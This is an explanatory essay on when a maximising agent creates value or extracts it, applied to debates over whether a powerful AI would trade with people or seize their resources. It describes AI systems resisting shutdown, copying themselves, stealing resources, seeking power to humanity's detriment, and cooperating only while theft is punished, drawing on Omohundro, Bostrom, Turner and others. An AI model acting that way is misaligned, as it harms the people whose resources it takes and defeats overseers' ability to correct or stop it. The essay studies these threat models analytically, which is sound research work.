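# Maximisation and extraction: when a powerful agent creates value and when it takes it from others

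## Creating value and taking it: definitions and how to tell them apart

In economics and decision theory, a maximiser is an agent that chooses the available action with the highest expected score on its objective. The agent may be a person, a firm, a government or a computer program, and the objective may be profit, votes or paperclips. Extraction means gaining by leaving others worse off than they would be without the agent. Its plainest form is seizure, which means taking someone's possessions by force and without payment. Taxation and fraud are other forms. Exchange is a transfer that both sides accept without either having threatened the other into it.

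A maximiser may use any of these, and writers on AI disagree about which a very capable one would use. Many people who work on AI safety expect it to take what it wants, partly because of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals find the same intermediate aims useful, including acquiring resources. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, uses standard economics to reply that a system far stronger than people and indifferent to them may still trade with them, or take only part of what they make, if it gains more that way. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, expects exchange to stop protecting people once they lose their leverage, meaning the ability to withhold something the stronger party needs or to harm it.

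Thompson and Mohseni disagree partly because they use different standards. Thompson considers whether people escape catastrophe, while Mohseni compares their position with the one they had before AI. A deal that leaves people alive but much poorer meets Thompson's standard but not Mohseni's, so the definitions need to make clear which standard they use.

### What "maximise" leaves open

An action's expected score is the sum of the scores of its possible results, with each score multiplied by the probability of that result. A maximiser takes the available action with the highest expected score. This definition fixes how the agent ranks actions, but which action ranks highest depends on what the agent can do, what it must give up for each option and what is included in the objective.

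Thompson describes a superintelligent system that wants as many paperclips as possible and gives human welfare no weight. To make them it needs zinc, which people own, and it can either buy the zinc at the market price or steal it. The best outcome for the system is to steal without being punished, because it saves the price. Buying is second best, and stealing and being punished is worst. So the system buys if it expects people to punish theft and steals if it expects them not to. Its goal and its indifference to people are the same in both cases. A record of honest purchases is therefore weak evidence of goodwill, since a system that cared nothing for its suppliers would have the same record for as long as it expected to do worse by stealing.

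*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI agents which faithfully serve different people can still come into conflict if those people's interests diverge. So an agent that does exactly what its owner wants may extract value from third parties on the owner's behalf.

Suppose an agent has three options, each worth 10 to it. It can make a trade that also leaves the other party 4 better off. It can seize goods worth 10. Or it can seize goods worth 10 in a raid that also destroys property worth another 15.

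| | Agent's change | Other party's change | Total change | Kind of interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | +10 | +4 | +14 | positive-sum |
| Quiet seizure | +10 | −10 | 0 | zero-sum |
| Raid | +10 | −25 | −15 | negative-sum |

An interaction is positive-sum if the parties' total gains are above zero, zero-sum if they equal zero and negative-sum if they are below it. An agent whose objective covers only its own holdings ignores these distinctions. It scores all three openings at 10, so something arbitrary, such as the order in which it considers them, will break the tie. If the raid yielded 10.1, the agent would raid, destroying value worth 15 to gain an extra 0.1. If the trade yielded 10.1 instead, it would trade. The other party does far better when the agent trades, but the agent's objective is the same in both cases.

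The accounting behind the table is short. Write *a* for the change in the agent's position, *b* for the change in everyone else's, and *T* for the change in the total. Since *T* = *a* + *b*,

*a* = *T* − *b*.

The agent's own gain equals the change in the total minus the change for others. For the trade that is 14 − 4, for the quiet seizure 0 − (−10), and for the raid −15 − (−25), each of which comes to 10. An agent can increase its gain by making the total larger or by making other people's part of it smaller, and many real actions do both. If the agent gains 10 from a scheme that leaves somebody else 4 worse off, the total rises by 6, so the scheme is both positive-sum and extractive. Showing that an activity creates wealth on balance therefore doesn't prove that nobody lost by it.

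Adding *a* to *b* makes sense only if both are in the same units, and scores on an objective have no natural scale. If all of a maximiser's scores are multiplied by ten, it will choose exactly as before. But the quiet seizure now scores +100 for the agent and −10 for its victim, so it has gone from zero-sum to positive-sum although nothing in the world has changed. Mohseni gives a similar warning about the number in his own model that represents how much an AI cares about people. A value such as 0.9 means something only relative to a choice of units. Money provides a common unit for goods that have prices, but using it this way treats a pound as equally important to everyone, which is a substantial assumption when one party is rich and the other is hungry.

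Economists often avoid the problem with the Pareto test, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. A change passes if someone gains and nobody loses. The test depends only on whether each party gains or loses, so the units don't matter. The trade passes, but the seizure and the raid fail. However, the test cannot distinguish a loss of 10 from a loss of 25. It also rejects every change that hurts anyone, however slightly and however much others gain.

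The test also takes the starting point as given, so whether a party has lost depends on which starting point is used. Crooked Timber's *The most misleading definition in economics* (2015) gives the extreme case of an allocation in which one person owns all the wealth and everyone else barely subsists. This can be "Pareto optimal" because any change that helps the others takes something from the owner. Even if the owner seized everything last year, returning it this year fails the test.

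### Worse off than what?

A farmer holds stores worth 10. An armed neighbour tells him he will end up with 2 unless he signs a paper that leaves him with 5. He signs, which makes him 3 better off than if he had refused, but 5 worse off than if the neighbour had never come.

The two comparisons use different benchmarks, both of which Mohseni names. The no-interaction baseline is what a party would have if the two had never dealt with each other, which is 10 here. The disagreement point is what a party gets if bargaining fails, which is 2 here. In bargaining theory, a party is guaranteed only its disagreement point. John Nash's 1950 solution, the standard prediction of how two parties split the gains from an agreement, picks the division that maximises the product of their gains above their disagreement points. Mohseni stresses that nothing in the theory ties those points to what the parties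 had before they met, and in a 1953 paper Nash let them depend on what each party can do to the other.

Some invented figures show how the farmer might end up with 5. The neighbour also starts with 10, and a raid would gain him 8 of the farmer's stores but lose him 6 in men and equipment. He would then have 12 and the farmer 2, a total of 14 instead of the 20 they have now. An agreement avoids that loss of 6. If the two have equal bargaining power, Nash's rule splits the 6 equally, because 3 × 3 is larger than the product of any other split, such as 2 × 4. Each gets 3 more than he would have after a raid, so the farmer ends with 5 and the neighbour with 15.

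Measured from the disagreement point, both men gained 3, so the agreement was a positive-sum bargain. Measured from the no-interaction baseline, the farmer lost 5 and the neighbour gained 5, so it was a zero-sum transfer. Both calculations are correct. But if the neighbour had been unable to raid, each man would have had 10 without any agreement, so there would have been no loss of 6 to avoid and the neighbour would have had nothing to sell. Mohseni concludes that, in general, an agreement can be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both sides and still leave the weaker one worse off than if they had never met. Because this can happen without a raid taking place, someone who checked only for violence, or only for a missing signature, would find nothing wrong with the farmer's agreement.

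Consent is therefore a poor guide to whether an exchange has happened, and the definition of exchange needs its clause about threats. Philosophers have studied such threats for decades under the heading of coercion. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* gives the usual starting point, which is that a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both definitions depend on a baseline. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article set the terms of the debate, distinguished what would normally happen from what morality requires to happen. He imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal looks like an offer compared with what normally happens, but it is a threat compared with what morality requires, since nobody should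 be beaten or enslaved. Nozick let the slave's own preference decide between the two baselines, which makes the proposal a threat, and critics have objected to making the answer depend so heavily on a subjective preference.

Harry Frankfurt proposed a different baseline, which the course handout *Coercion* (2026) explains with the example of a shopkeeper. A merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than they normally are, but he is making a poorer offer, not a threat. Frankfurt's "subtraction baseline" leaves out the proposer's own contribution, and it comes close to the no-interaction baseline in bargaining. In those terms, a proposal is an offer if refusing it leaves the other party where it would have been without the proposer, and a threat if refusing it leaves that party worse off. The merchant's customer can refuse and keep his money, as if the shop had never opened,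 but the farmer cannot refuse and keep his 10. By this test the slave also faces a threat, because without the owner there would be no beatings to suspend. The normal course of events is an unreliable baseline because extraction that has gone on for years becomes part of it.

Two further cases in Kiener's entry show the limits of the approach. In David Zimmerman's case, someone offers a worker a badly paid job while preventing her from looking for work elsewhere. The job is better than no job, but without him she could have chosen among other employers, and against that baseline she has probably lost. In Joel Feinberg's case, a rich man offers to pay for the treatment that will save a poor woman's child if she sleeps with him. The child would be just as ill had he never existed, so by the no-interaction test he has made an offer. Feinberg still calls it coercive because she has no acceptable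 alternative. Most readers will think the man's conduct vile whatever it is called. Extraction, as defined here, covers only some of the ways one party can wrong another, and it does not cover every profit from someone's desperation. Many would also call some threats legitimate, such as a police officer's "drop the gun or I will shoot".

### Monopoly, deceit, pollution and competition

Most disputes concern dealings that both create value and take it, and monopoly pricing is the textbook example. Economists measure its effects by surplus. Econlib's *Gordon Tullock* defines a buyer's surplus as the most he would have paid minus what he paid, and a seller's surplus as what she received minus the least she would have accepted.

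Suppose a medicine costs 2 a dose to make. The first buyer would pay nearly 10, and willingness to pay falls steadily by 1 for each further dose. If many firms compete, the price falls to 2, the firms sell 8 doses and buyers get a surplus of 32. A single seller makes the most profit by charging 6. She sells 4 doses and earns a profit of 16, while the buyers' surplus falls to 8. The remaining 8 goes to nobody, because people who would pay more than 2 but less than 6 no longer buy the medicine.

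Whether she has extracted value depends on how she came to have a monopoly, since the price, the quantity and the customers' willingness to pay are the same in both of these cases. If she invented the medicine and nobody else would have, her customers are 8 better off than they would be without her, and she has only kept most of the gain. If other firms were ready to sell at 2 and she had them shut down, she has extracted value, because her customers have 8 instead of the 32 they would have had without her. This extraction is negative-sum, since they lose 24 and she gains 16.

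A person who is deceived can accept a transfer and still lose by it. Suppose a man pays 10 for a used car that the seller has led him to believe is sound. A sound car would be worth 14 to him, but this one is worth only 3 to either of them, so he loses 7 and the seller gains 7. Nobody threatened him, but he agreed to buy a sound car and didn't get one, which is why fraud counts as extraction and not as exchange. Smaller lies are harder to classify. Suppose instead that the car is worth 12 to the buyer, and a lie about its age gets him to pay 11 when he would otherwise have bargained the price down to 9. The lie cost him 2, but he is still 1 better off than if he had never met the seller. By the no-interaction test, this sale involves no extraction. The lie still wronged the buyer, which a comparison with honest dealing would show.

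Pollution involves no offer that anyone could refuse. Suppose a dye works saves 10 by emptying its waste into a river, and a fishery downstream loses 25. The gain and loss are the same as in the raid, but a raider needs a victim who owns something, while the dye works would save 10 even if nobody fished. The saving can still reasonably be counted as extraction, because it comes from using up clean water that others relied on without paying them.

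Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, explained why ordinary business produces such results. Industrialists are interested in the private net product of their investments, which is what they get back, and not in the social net product, which includes the effects on everyone else. Self-interest tends to equalise private returns across uses, but it equalises social returns only where the two are the same. Suppose an owner can put 100 into dyeing and get back 110, or into a bakery and get back 108. He chooses dyeing. If the extra dye kills fish worth 30, dyeing yields only 80 to society as a whole, compared with 108 from the bakery. He bears the fishermen no ill will, but their loss does not appear in his accounts.

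Ordinary competition poses the opposite problem for the definition. Suppose a new baker opens with better bread and the old baker loses half his trade. The old baker is worse off than if the newcomer had never opened, and the newcomer gained at his expense. Similarly, a runner loses a race whether his opponent runs faster or trips him up, two ways of winning that Hirshleifer mentions in *The Dark Side of the Force*, a collection of essays on the economics of conflict.

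One way to tell the cases apart is to look at how the rivalry affects third parties. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) defines conflict as interaction in which parties choose costly inputs that work against one another, and reserves "pure conflict" for cases where the struggle does third parties no good. Two football teams work against each other, and the crowd gets a better match. The bakers' rivalry gives the town better bread, whereas the town would have less bread if one baker burned down the other's shop. Counting third parties helps us judge the total, but the old baker has still lost. To deny that he is a victim of extraction, we have to add that he owned his shop and his flour but not his customers' future purchases. That is a judgement about entitlement, like Nozick's moral baseline, and it can't be derived by adding up gains and losses.

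### Production and appropriation in economic thought

Economists drew this distinction early but, according to scholars of conflict, later neglected it. In an 1881 passage that opens Skaperdas and Vaidya's study, Francis Edgeworth called self-interested action contract if the people it affects consent to it and, in a wide sense, war if they don't. In 1906, Pareto distinguished effort spent producing and transforming goods from effort spent on the "appropriation of goods produced by others". These definitions can classify the same action differently. The dye works is producing by Pareto's definition, but because it affects the fishery without consent, Edgeworth's definition also makes it an act of war.

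Franz Oppenheimer, a German sociologist of the same period, distinguished two ways of satisfying wants. He called a person's own labour, and the exchange of it for equivalent labour by others, the economic means. He called the uncompensated appropriation of other people's labour the political means. He insisted that both serve the same purpose and differ only in method. Likewise, a maximiser can pursue the same goal by creating value or by taking it.

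Oppenheimer also claimed that the state is the political means in organised form and that every early state arose from conquest. Most historians of his day rejected this, as he admitted, but the definitions don't depend on it. His argument includes a more widely useful observation, that taking requires something to take. In his account, hunters had little worth carrying off and no work for a captive, so they killed their prisoners or adopted them. Herdsmen could make prisoners mind cattle, and began to keep slaves. Peasants with land to spare gained nothing from raiding other peasants, who owned only the same things they did. He explained each group's conduct by what the stronger party stood to gain, without supposing that the groups differ by nature in their wish to live well.

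Mainstream economics concentrated on production and exchange. Pigou took up Pareto's remark only to state his assumption that laws exist, and mostly work, to prevent "mere appropriation" by people such as highwaymen and card-sharpers. DBx (2017), an economics blogger critical of government intervention, quotes this passage and would add politicians to the list, arguing that a tariff is like a private gunman's demand for money from anyone who buys foreign goods. Pigou's assumption removes most of the difficulty from the subject, because a maximiser will trade if the law makes theft unprofitable. Hirshleifer complained in 1993 that economists had described the benign side of self-interest so thoroughly that they had almost forgotten "crime, war, and politics". He explained both predation and exchange with the same assumptions of optimising individuals and social equilibrium. Exchange increases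 total wealth, while predation redistributes it and uses some of it up in the struggle.

Gordon Tullock, an American economist, showed how large that last item might be. He was addressing a puzzle about monopolies and tariffs, which economists deplored even though their measured costs were tiny. According to Econlib, Arnold Harberger had put the loss from monopoly in the United States in the 1950s at about 0.1 percent of national product. In a later account of his idea, Tullock reproduced a table of estimates for several countries, none above 1 percent. *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (Tullock, 2008), a reprint of his 1967 article, quotes Robert Mundell's warning that someone would conclude that economics "has ceased to be important" unless the tools behind such studies were re-examined.

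The figures were small because they left out the resources people use to obtain or resist transfers. In the medicine example, the standard method counts only the 8 that goes to nobody as a loss. It counts the 16 that passes from buyers to the seller as a transfer, because her gain cancels their loss. Tullock's objection is easiest to see with theft. If theft only moved bicycles from one person to another, society would lose nothing in total. But the chance of a free bicycle draws people into thieving, and the risk of losing one makes owners buy locks and pay for police. The labour and steel used this way could have gone into something else. The Independent Institute quotes Tullock as saying that the transfer "may be costless", but that the prospect of it leads people to invest in obtaining or resisting it.

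We can estimate the waste with a formula that Skaperdas and Vaidya use for contests. In its simplest version, each party's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Suppose two firms lobby for the medicine monopoly, which is worth 16 to the winner. If each spends 4, each has an even chance and an expected profit of 8 − 4 = 4. Neither firm can gain by changing its own spending, since raising it to 5 or cutting it to 3 would reduce its expected profit to about 3.9. So each spends 4, and lobbying uses up half the prize. With ten firms, each spends 1.44, and lobbying uses up 14.4 of the 16. The standard method put the loss from the monopoly at 8. Adding the lobbying raises that loss to 16 with two firms and 22.4 with ten.

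This calculation assumes that lobbying uses up real resources, such as lawyers' working days. A cash bribe would be a transfer, though it might set off a contest for the job of the official who receives it. The calculation also assumes that lobbying produces nothing useful, but Skaperdas and Vaidya allow that litigation and lobbying sometimes bring out the truth.

The Independent Institute's article raises a different objection, that a householder's lock is not wasteful because it protects a home far more cheaply than a policeman at the door all night. Both sides have a point because they use different baselines. The lock is a sensible purchase given that burglars exist, but Tullock was comparing against a world without them, and by that measure the lock and the burglar's tools and time are all losses.

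Skaperdas and Vaidya have collected modern estimates of what conflict costs, and argue that these costs far exceed the losses that economics textbooks concentrate on. Estimates of the distortion caused by taxes run from 0.5 to 2.48 percent of GDP, and for trade restrictions from 0.01 to 0.2 percent. World military spending in 2023 was about 2.3 percent of world GDP, just below the highest estimate for taxes, so their argument depends more on the destruction and lost growth caused by actual fighting. One study in their survey, covering 115 conflicts over 75 years, finds that countries at war lose on average 13 percent of GDP over ten years, and 20 percent in civil wars. These losses fall on the countries that fight, so they do not describe an average economy. Blomberg and Hess provide a closer comparison with the tax estimates. They put the cost of conflict across a large sample of countries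 over thirty years at 8 percent of consumption on average. Even allowing that consumption is only part of GDP, that is well above the highest estimate for taxes.

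## The argument that strong optimisers end up taking

Because conflict is so costly, even a selfish maximiser has reason to avoid a fight if it would bear part of the loss. People who expect a very capable AI to take what it wants think that it would bear little of it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Resources such as energy, matter and money help with almost any goal.
2. Other people hold resources that the agent could use.
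3. Taking those resources is the cheapest way for the agent to get them.
4. Nothing the agent would lose by taking them outweighs the gain.

If all four steps are true, a maximiser will take things from others. Instrumental convergence supports only step 1, and step 2 is a plain observation about the world. Step 3 compares the resources an agent uses directly in taking something with those it would use to buy it, make it or find it where nobody owns it. Step 4 covers later consequences, such as retaliation, suppliers who stay away, and any harm to the owners that the agent's own objective penalises.

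Steps 1 and 2 are true of a smelter owner who needs zinc, but step 3 or step 4 can still be false. If guards make stealing zinc more expensive than buying it, he will buy it, and step 3 is false. He will also buy it if theft is easy but the miners would stop digging after the first robbery, in which case step 4 is false.

### Omohundro and Bostrom on resources

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) gave step 1 its best-known early form. In it, Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In a short conference talk about the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he said that a robot built to play chess will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and try to steal resources unless its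 designers are very careful. He reasoned that more space, time, matter and free energy help with almost every goal, and that an agent has no built-in concern for anyone it hurts in getting them.

The first half of that reason is step 1. The second half removes one deterrent from step 4, the agent's concern for its victims, and leaves the others in place. The talk doesn't compare the cost of stealing computer time with the cost of renting it. It does discuss other agents, partly as a danger to the robot. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles, and rivals can profit from such mistakes. Omohundro also described a case, credited to Carl Shulman, where an agent gives itself a desire to punish anyone who harms it, even when doing so leaves it worse off, and lets others see that it has this desire. Such a threat can deter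 an attacker that doesn't care about its victim.

His later text *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) predicts that AI systems will try to acquire others' resources, and lists "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder" as possible means. The motive is the same for trade as for murder, so it can't determine which one the agent uses.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea into a general thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012). He began with what he called the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. His version of instrumental convergence is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue aims such as acquiring resources, because these aims would help with so many goals in so many situations. He argued that an agent with mature technology could turn matter and energy into computers, backup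 systems or defences, and that launching a single self-copying space probe could start the colonisation of much of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use what the probes collected to guard that planet.

Bostrom's main example assumes that the agent has no serious rivals and colonises only uninhabited places. Gathering matter that nobody owns or uses is not extraction, so the example shows how strong the motive in step 1 might be, but not that the agent would take anything from others.

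Bostrom was more cautious about agents that have to deal with others. An agent competing with others of similar power may find that expansion doesn't pay off, and a latecomer may find everything already claimed. If an agent is unsure whether powerful rivals exist, Bostrom thought, strategic considerations complicate its reasons to expand in ways nobody yet fully understood. He added that an agent others can't trust may miss out on good trades, so it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others verify the change.

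However, Bostrom did not expect cooperation to be safe for people. An agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi might cooperate as long as cooperation produced the most digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, he wrote, its behavior would "instantly take a sinister turn". Thompson's paperclip maker likewise buys zinc only while it expects people to punish theft.

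### Benson-Tilsen and Soares's toy universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, tried to formalise the argument mathematically. They model a universe divided into regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action for each. The resources it sends to a region determine which actions it can take there. The action and the region's current state then determine the region's next state and the resources that come back. When the agent stops, it scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores. It chooses the whole plan that gives the highest total.

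The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes its score. The proofs of the three theorems concern "non-null" actions and "cheap lunches". A non-null action yields resources that the agent didn't put in. A cheap lunch is a plan for a single region that may tie up some resources but consumes none of them and yields something new.

- If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with some optimal plan, then at least one optimal plan draws new resources from that region.
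- If those resources also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could reach without them, every optimal plan draws new resources from the region.
- The second result still holds if the agent cares about the region, as long as the improvement elsewhere is larger than the biggest difference the region's state can make to its score.

The proof of the second theorem replaces any plan that takes nothing from the region with one that collects the cheap lunch and uses it elsewhere. The score for the region stays the same and the score elsewhere rises, so the original plan was not the best.

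In their example, the Bit Universe, each region is a row of cells, and each cell holds a 0, a 1 or an X, which marks a wasted cell. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, which permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also use a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it may weight some regions more than others.

Suppose the agent's home region holds four 0s, and each 1 there would score 1 point. A second region holds four 1s, which is how the people living there like it. If the agent leaves that region alone, it has to burn two of its own cells to change the other two, and scores 2 points at home. If it burns all four of the inhabitants' cells, it can change all four of its own and score 4. The table adds the points the agent gets for any 1s left in the inhabited region, at different weights.

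| Points for each 1 left in the inhabited region | Total if the agent leaves the region alone | Total if it burns the whole region |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 4 |

An agent that gives the inhabitants' cells a quarter of the weight of its own still burns them all. If it gives them more than half the weight, it leaves them alone. But the inhabitants are safe in the last row only because they and the agent both like 1s. If they preferred 0s, giving their region more weight would not save it, because the agent would change or burn the 0s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an optimal plan leaves at most one 0 in any region that the agent cares about.

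The model treats the inhabitants of this universe as part of the landscape, not as players. What happens in a region depends only on its present state and on what the agent does there, and the model can include other agents only if the maximiser can predict how each region will respond to its actions. A well-defended region could resist by returning fewer resources than the agent sent in, but only those resources are at risk there. People who lose their ore cannot attack the agent's factory in the next region or persuade a third region to stop trading with it.

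Much of the argument depends on this assumption, which excludes from step 4 every form of retaliation that crosses a border. Step 3 corresponds to the "cheap lunch" condition, under which the theorems apply only where the agent can get resources without using any up. In the Bit Universe, burning a cell yields one unit of energy, and nobody can prevent it.

The theorems also don't show that the agent takes resources from others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use "seize" for any action that increases the agent's resources, so buying ore counts as well as robbing the mine. A proof that every optimal plan contains a non-null action doesn't show which of these the agent chose. They accept that their agent would trade for as long as trade gained it more than force. They expect that to last only while the machine is not much more powerful than the human race as a whole, but this is a judgement about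 when force would gain more, which they add to the model.

They do have a good answer to people who think that a powerful AI would ignore the Earth because space is so much richer. A mining company with one excellent mine will still open a second if it is also profitable. To show that an AI would leave the Earth alone, one has to show that it would lose more than it gained by stripping the planet, which they find implausible. Each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day, and an average square metre holds about a hundred million joules in living matter. These figures measure the possible gain but not the possible loss, which depends on what people could do to stop the agent.

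### Why more options can leave an agent worse off

A simpler theorem underlies these. If an agent gains new options, and its old ones remain just as easy to use and have the same results, the best outcome it can achieve cannot get worse, because it can ignore the new options and do what it would have done before. Formally, if every option in *A* is also in *B*, the maximum score over *B* is at least as high as the maximum over *A*.

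*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) develops this into an account of power. An agent's options are the sets of odds it can bring about over possible outcomes, and a position gives more power if it offers a wider range of options. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to prefer the first. If the larger range extends the smaller one in every direction, as a large sum of money might, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will prefer the position that offers it.

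The condition that the old options stay available can easily fail when other people see what the agent is doing and respond. Suppose a town earns 6 a year by trading with its neighbour. Raising an army would add the option of a raid worth 8. If the neighbour didn't notice, the town's best option would improve from 6 to 8. But if the neighbour sees the army, closes its market and builds a wall, so that a raid yields only 3, the town's best option falls from 6 to 3. The theorem is still true but doesn't apply here, because the town lost the option to trade when it gained the option to raid.

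An agent can therefore gain by giving up options. If the town publicly disbands its army, it can no longer raid its neighbour, but the neighbour may start trading with it again. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, count cases like this among the exceptions to instrumental convergence. An agent might change its own goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it. The exception holds only if others can see what the agent is like and are free to respond. An agent that can hide its army, or whose neighbour has nowhere else to trade, can raid the neighbour and still trade with it.

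### Power with one agent and with several

The most influential formal treatment of power-seeking is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains and criticises it. Turner and colleagues define the power of a situation as how well an agent could do from there on average, across the different goals it might have:

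Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *s* is the agent's present state and *R*(*s*) is its reward in that state. *V*\*(*s*) is the total reward it can collect from *s* onwards if it acts as well as possible. γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount on each further step into the future, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts the present reward because power concerns only what the agent can still influence. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

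Suppose an agent can move to any one of three rooms and stay there for ever, and each room's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Under the formula, the agent's power is the average value of the best of three random numbers, which is 3/4. If the agent can only shut down, with a reward drawn in the same way, its power is 1/2. If it can choose among all four states, shutdown is the best of them only a quarter of the time.

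Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose one state offers all the possibilities of another under different labels. Then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among states give the first state more power as give the second more. Since shutdown usually leads to no other state, most shufflings favour avoiding it. From this they conjecture that the best policies for a patient agent tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents. The conjecture goes well beyond the theorem, which concerns one agent in an environment with fixed rules.

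With several agents, how much each can achieve depends on what the others do. One way to extend the definition is to count what an agent can guarantee itself even if everyone else plays against it. In a two-player constant-sum game, the payoffs add up to the same total, say 10, whatever the players do. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that if the most one player can guarantee itself is an average of 6, the most the other can guarantee is 4. Any power one player gains is therefore taken from the other, so raising the first player's guarantee to 7 lowers the second's to 3.

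But the conclusion follows from the assumption that the total is fixed. Suppose two villages can each guarantee themselves 5 from their own land, and a jointly built road would raise that to 7 each. The road gives both villages more power, which a constant-sum model rules out by assumption. Two armies fighting over one well may be close to constant-sum, but a buyer and seller can both gain from a deal, even though they may argue over how to divide the gain.

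Tarsney's example at the opposite extreme is a group of friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that they will accept any topping one of them suggests. Each has complete power over the order without reducing the others' power. He thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous once agents want different things and won't give way, but he leaves open exactly when seeking power requires an agent to disempower others.

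### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow challenges step 1 in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He uses decision theory to work out which choices an agent with randomly drawn desires would tend to make. In a draft of the paper, he concluded that we should not think it more likely than not that the agent would make choices that promote its own survival or acquire resources. He did find some tendency to keep options open, but disempowering humanity might close options, because it would leave the agent fewer others to interact with. That is a reason for the agent to keep people around, though not necessarily to leave them their property.

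Gallow also warns against making the claim true by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is bound to be useful, and nothing interesting follows. Tarsney replies that his simple results still have consequences, because an agent that values a stronger position will take risks to reach it. Suppose an agent expects a score of 0.4 if it stays where it is, 0.9 if it gains control, and 0 if it tries and fails. It will make the attempt if the chance of failure is below 5/9, or about 56 percent. Tarsney acknowledges that an agent will accept much less risk if it already expects to do well. If it expects 0.8 without control, it will try only if the chance of failure is below 1/9.

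He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose, which limits his own argument. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster prefers the first position, because the second would leave a 1/6 chance of the disaster. An agent that only wants one prize prefers the second, where its chance of getting the prize is 1/2 instead of 1/3, so neither position is simply more powerful.

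This difficulty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, because an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can get whatever it wants. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about an AI with a good chance of near-total control than about an AI with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and means giving up other things worth having. Step 1 is therefore most informative when steps 3 and 4 are most plausible, since an agent near total control has little to fear from anyone it robs.

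Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this is enough to show that agents would permanently disempower humanity to get it. He separates three claims: that something would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. So he rejects step 4 for himself and wants an argument that it would be true of an AI.

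He doesn't think that counting possible goals provides one. In Turner and colleagues' model, he replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. Once the agent enters this network, it can never leave. If Dreamland has twelve states and there are three rooms outside it, random rewards of the earlier kind make a Dreamland state the best one 80 percent of the time. By the original reasoning, most agents would then go to Dreamland and stay there. If that is right, adding a Dreamland is an easy remedy for the danger. If a sensible agent would treat all twelve states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the argument about shutdown loses its force too.

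Thorstad adds that we can learn little about an agent with particular goals from how it would act if those goals were shuffled. He would much rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. If the values he puts on those two outcomes were swapped, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become a robber. Similarly, training doesn't pick an AI's goals at random.

This criticism doesn't apply to one part of Tarsney's work, his result about positions that extend an agent's range in every direction. That result holds for every agent that prefers some outcomes to others, so it doesn't depend on counting goals. It does assume that the agent judges actions only by their outcomes. Tarsney allows that an AI might dislike seeking power as such, and he doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

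Developers might still produce an AI with badly wrong goals by accident. Thorstad agrees that training sometimes rewards the wrong thing and that goals that worked in training can produce the wrong behaviour elsewhere. One system that learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. He doubts that such errors would grow large enough to make an AI accept the ruin of humanity for the sake of its goals, especially in systems that learn from much of what people have written. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understands the moral objection, but much weaker evidence about what a powerful agent would do, because an agent with other aims would have reason to give the same answer. Thorstad notes that a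 system that intended to disempower people would gain nothing by saying so.

The third theorem in the toy universe gives the best reply to Thorstad's bank example. Concern for others prevents taking only if it outweighs the gain, and in the table a real but small concern changed nothing. Thorstad's scruples matter more to him than the money in a bank. For an AI, both quantities are unknown, and the gain may grow with its abilities while its concern stays the same. Thorstad is right that usefulness alone doesn't show that the gain would outweigh the concern. Tarsney thinks that even a 50 percent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. He most wants to know how likely such an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is small and failure would be very bad for it.

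## Comparative advantage when one side is better at everything

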